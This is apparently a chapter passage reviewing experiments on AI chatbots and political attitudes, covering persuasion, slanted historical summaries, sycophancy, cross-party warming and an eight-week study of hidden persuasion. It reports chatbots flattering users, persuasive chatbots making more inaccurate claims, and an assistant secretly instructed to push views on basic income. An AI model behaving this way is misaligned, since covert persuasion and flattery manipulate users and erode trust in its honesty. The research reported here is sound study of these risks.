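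Neither of them is ever certain about the other, so this isn't common knowledge in the strict sense. They need a reliable guess about the audience. A newspaper's readers can base one on its circulation, the size of the headline and the copies they see on the train. Post readers who received an AI answer had no such clues, so they couldn't tell whether it had gone to ten people or ten thousand, or whether others had read the same words.

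Links in AI answers can take readers to articles that they know other people can read too. But in the Post's experiment, people opened a cited article after only 14% of searches with AI answers. After another 22%, they searched again without opening an article, compared with 10% in the comparison group.

A company could supply some of the missing clues by publishing what its assistant tells people about a topic such as an election, and how many people have asked. Grok's public replies on X already work a little like this. Personalization would make such a record less useful. If Marta knows that the assistant adapts its answers to each user, she can learn from the record what people in general might read, but not what the assistant told Jon.

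## Do conversations with assistants change political attitudes and loyalties?

Marta can read an assistant's answer about the bridge without believing it. Audits record what assistants write, and website logs record what people open, but neither shows whether anyone's politics changed, so researchers test that with randomized experiments. Most take less than half an hour, and the researchers usually choose the subject and pay people to discuss it. This control makes it easier to tell what caused a change, but few people use an assistant that way at home.

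### Chatbots told to persuade

In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. When Lin's team repeated the experiment during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, participants moved about 10 points.

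Someone who strongly prefers Trump can move 3.9 points toward Harris and still vote for him, so the result doesn't show that people changed sides. Participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it's unclear whether the effect would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which Burn-Murdoch cited to justify the weight in his formula. The three UK experiments had a combined sample of 76,977. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement again.

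The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position, and moved those who initially disagreed with it an average of 15.2 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Personalization made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender, ideology and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the effect, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in Hackenburg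 and colleagues' experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

This is good evidence against the fear that an assistant with a file on every citizen could persuade each of them of anything. It is much less informative about accommodation, because the model in these experiments used what it knew about a person to argue for a fixed position, whereas GPT in Timoneda's audit changed its position to suit the person.

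The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the more persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

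Chatbots can also affect what people do, according to two further experiments with 17,950 responses, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

A reputation for political bias can make a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. If politicians convince their supporters that an assistant belongs to the other side, it will correct fewer of the supporters' mistakes, which makes it less likely to spread expert opinion as Williams hopes. It would also have more trouble converting them to the other side's views.

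### Slanted history

People usually ask assistants for information. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether factual answers can also change opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote some in response to a neutral request and others with a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate.

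Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, neutral request | 3.57 |
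| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |

Summaries from the neutral request moved readers 0.1 points in a liberal direction compared with Wikipedia, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they chose history because people's understanding of it influences their identities. Dolan (2026) reports in the same article, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the researchers deliberately picked obscure events. Karell thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm opinions about the attacks.

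By that reasoning, assistants would have the least influence on the stories that matter most to national identity, such as a war of independence, because adults know them best. Children hearing those stories for the first time might be easier to influence. The experiment doesn't settle either point, because it measured opinions about strikes and school curricula, not how people felt about the United States. Participants also read only one text. Karell says small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but that nobody has tested this.

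### Chatbots that flatter

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a set position whether or not people liked it, but pessimists worry more about chatbots that agree with people. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated, and that the researchers warned of AI "echo chambers".

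However, the chatbots that had these effects were deliberately sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes. The Rathje experiments are better evidence of what a more flattering product could do than of what ordinary assistants do now.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment suggests that mild flattery may not drive people apart. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot.

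The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, and gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't used a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82% predicted that people would move further apart.

For example, suppose Ana plans to put nearly all her savings into shares and Ben plans to put in almost nothing. The chatbot mostly praises both plans, but it also tells Ana that she could lose a third of her money in a bad year, and tells Ben that inflation will eat into his cash. Neither had considered the risk in their own plan, so both move toward the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people also learn to discount flattery, which fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who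 used it less.

The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence, but even its users ended up no further apart than people who hadn't chatted. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people like validation, but people may like some flattery and dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

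These results are more reassuring about savings advice than about politics, because people don't usually see a preference for shares as a matter of group loyalty. Still, Rathje and colleagues also found no effect when they tested standard models on highly polarized issues, so one short conversation with an ordinary assistant probably does little to make people more extreme. Neither study tested the effect of months of flattery.

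Flattery may do more damage to the way people deal with each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and repair the relationship. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and concludes that such chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships.

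This research concerned friends and partners, not political opponents. But people in a political coalition also have to admit mistakes and patch up quarrels, as the members of ISAIAH did after the abortion ruling. If assistants make people worse at this, they could weaken political groups without changing anyone's opinions.

### Feelings toward the two parties

Chatbots can also make people feel warmer toward their political opponents, at least for a short time. Hruschka and Appel found this in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2026), using a chatbot that listened and asked questions while it disagreed. People who had talked to it were also more willing to talk to opponents. Both this chatbot and one that simply argued back left people with less extreme views than those of people who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

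Other researchers have had chatbots play a supporter of the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) suggests that part of the hostility between the parties comes from mistaken beliefs. At the start, Democrats thought that the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly consumption, when in fact the average Republican supported it. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot from the other party corrected such beliefs. One experiment with 679 Democrats compared this conversation with a chat about cats and dogs and with a game of *Space Invaders*. The Republican chatbot made participants warmer toward Republicans by nearly 0.6 standard deviations, so the improvement didn't come merely from chatting or having fun.

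Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinions independently. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and explain their position. Each then discussed it with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Before the conversation, people rated their own party an average of 47.5 points above the other on a 100-point scale.

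The baseline was a chatbot that shared the participant's party and opinion. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt 2.3 points cooler toward their own party. Participants' opinions on the issue barely changed.

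Warming toward opponents could make it easier to see them as fellow citizens. Cooling toward one's own party could do the same, but it could also lead people to lose interest in politics altogether. The difference between people's ratings of the two sides doesn't show which change occurred. The researchers did not report any change in how participants felt about the country.

The effects also did not last. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the gap between the parties no longer differed among the groups. People who had met a dissenter from their own party still thought its members were further from them on the issue, but no other difference remained. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so a company would have little commercial reason to offer them.

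A chatbot isn't always better than simpler methods. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue either for their own view or against it, with a chatbot or in an essay. Arguing for their own view against a chatbot made people less polarized than playing devil's advocate with one. But the chatbot versions combined did no better than the essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

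People who argued their own side against the chatbot also ended up about a third of a standard deviation less supportive of democratic norms than people who wrote an essay for their own side. Being friendlier to opponents therefore doesn't guarantee stronger support for the rules both sides share.

Changes in attitudes toward people outside the national community may fade in the same way. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) includes an experiment with 554 people in the UK, which found no significant effect on how participants saw refugees when measured two weeks after the conversations. There were signs that a role-play version might have lasting effects, but the researchers say a larger experiment is needed to confirm this.

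### Help with messages and the choice of group

In all of these experiments, one person talked with one chatbot. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, studied what happens when people talk to each other with an AI system's help. They recruited 557 people for 60 online sessions of 6 to 15 participants. In each session, people split into groups of two to four and discussed a controversial political topic for three minutes. They could then stay, join another group or start a new one. They did this four times.

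In a third of the sessions, people wrote their own messages. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that helped each person express their own view. In the rest, its suggestions also took into account what the other group members thought. For example, if Jon wrote that a new bypass was a waste of money, the individual version might suggest a clearer argument against it. The group-aware version might add that he understood why Marta wanted a quieter street.

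GPT-4o's suggestions made up 45% of the messages in the individual version and 37% in the group-aware version, and people sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. Individual help led people to send up to 38% more messages. Group-aware help led to a smaller increase but made messages friendlier, including the ones people wrote themselves.

Huq and colleagues then measured how like-minded the groups were on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean people were more often grouped with others who shared their opinion. With group-aware help, the score fell by 0.135 over the session, so the groups became more mixed. With individual help, the score didn't differ significantly from the score in sessions without AI, but the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than they did without AI.

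Only 6.4% of people changed their opinion. About a third switched groups after each round, with or without the AI system's help, but the system affected which groups they joined. A test of attitudes would have missed this, because people can stop talking to each other without changing their views.

This is the most direct experimental evidence on whether personalization itself divides people, because the researchers varied whether the AI system adapted to one person or to the group. It partly supports the pessimists. Individual tailoring drew the groups' opinions apart but didn't clearly make people sort themselves by opinion, and changing the instructions made the groups more mixed. The participants were strangers with no reason to stay loyal to a group they had joined a few minutes earlier. Members of a church, a union or a party branch would probably be less ready to leave.

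### What the experiments measured about the nation

These experiments mainly measured opinions on issues, preferences between candidates, certainty, feelings about parties or choice of group, rather than the strength of national identity. The evidence that a medium can change how strongly people feel they belong to a nation still comes from cases such as African football matches, not from assistants.

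Two studies come close to testing whether conversations with assistants change political loyalties. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) measured collective national narcissism, roughly the belief that one's nation is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. The researchers told participants that they would talk to either "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI", supposedly from different countries, though both were GPT-4o. The supposed origin made no difference to how persuasive the model was. But the researchers measured national narcissism before the conversation, so the study can't show whether talking to an AI system changed it.

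*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) is about who belongs. Participants gave their view on how immigrants from Latin America and other people in the United States could best live together, then exchanged five rounds of messages with a chatbot. Except in a comparison group, the chatbot described immigrants and other residents as one common group, as separate groups, or as groups that keep their own identities within a larger one. The last framing describes a dual identity, such as feeling both Mexican and American.

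The study tested whether these framings make people more willing to help immigrants, and a person could become more generous without changing whom she counts as a compatriot. A chatbot instructed to talk about identity is also more like a government's national assistant than like ChatGPT helping with a tax form. Researchers could cheaply measure whether assistants change identity by asking people, before and after a few months of using one, whether they identify more with their nation or with a smaller group, as the surveys around football matches did.

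### Persuasion in daily use

People in short experiments talk to a chatbot that is new to them, but an assistant someone has used for months might be more persuasive because they trust it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the idea that familiarity matters. In the study, 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. The model remembered earlier conversations with some people, had details from a survey for others, and had neither for the rest. How close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization.

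Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant people had grown used to could change their political opinions. They built their own platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used an assistant could bring over its notes on their preferences. After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and followed them for eight more weeks, paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

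One group of 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. When a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, the assistant was to argue briefly against the user's view, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, the 632 people in one of these two groups also each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

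Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. An average person who moved 0.36 standard deviations would pass about 14% of other people on the scale, compared with about 1% for a move of 0.034. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

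The assistant seldom had a chance to persuade people about basic income. Halfway through the study, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen the policy mentioned, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page. That raised the share to 60%, but the assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

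Lack of opportunity explains only part of the result. Being in this group raised a person's chance of meeting the assistant's argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who met the argument, the average effect on them is:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations didn't move any further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief remark about another subject is much weaker than a sustained argument. In a typical conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

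The researchers' other tests make it unlikely that the models were simply bad at persuasion. In one, both of the platform's models moved people by more than half a standard deviation in conversations about basic income. Before the main experiment, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that praised it. Participants' opinions of social media rose by 0.17 standard deviations and were still about 0.10 higher three weeks later.

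People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more opinions, but it would be more likely to drive users away or get caught.

Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterm elections. Velez and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, which found that 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly. At the broader rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss these subjects about 30 times a year, though most of those conversations wouldn't involve an attempt to persuade anyone.

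Effects could be smaller or larger outside this study. Few people have firm opinions on basic income, so Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on an issue such as abortion. Participants also knew that they might see persuasive content. Effects could be larger if a company trained a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, or let it argue about politics more often. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

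The experiment is the best available evidence on whether a company could quietly change its users' minds on an issue during ordinary use. It doesn't test the effect of flattery, because the assistant argued against each person's view. If the assistant had been more persuasive, it would have drawn supporters and opponents of basic income closer together.

The study doesn't test for a loss of common ground either, because everyone in it, including the comparison groups, used an assistant for twelve weeks. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to compare assistant users with people who don't use one, and ask about shared knowledge as well as opinions.
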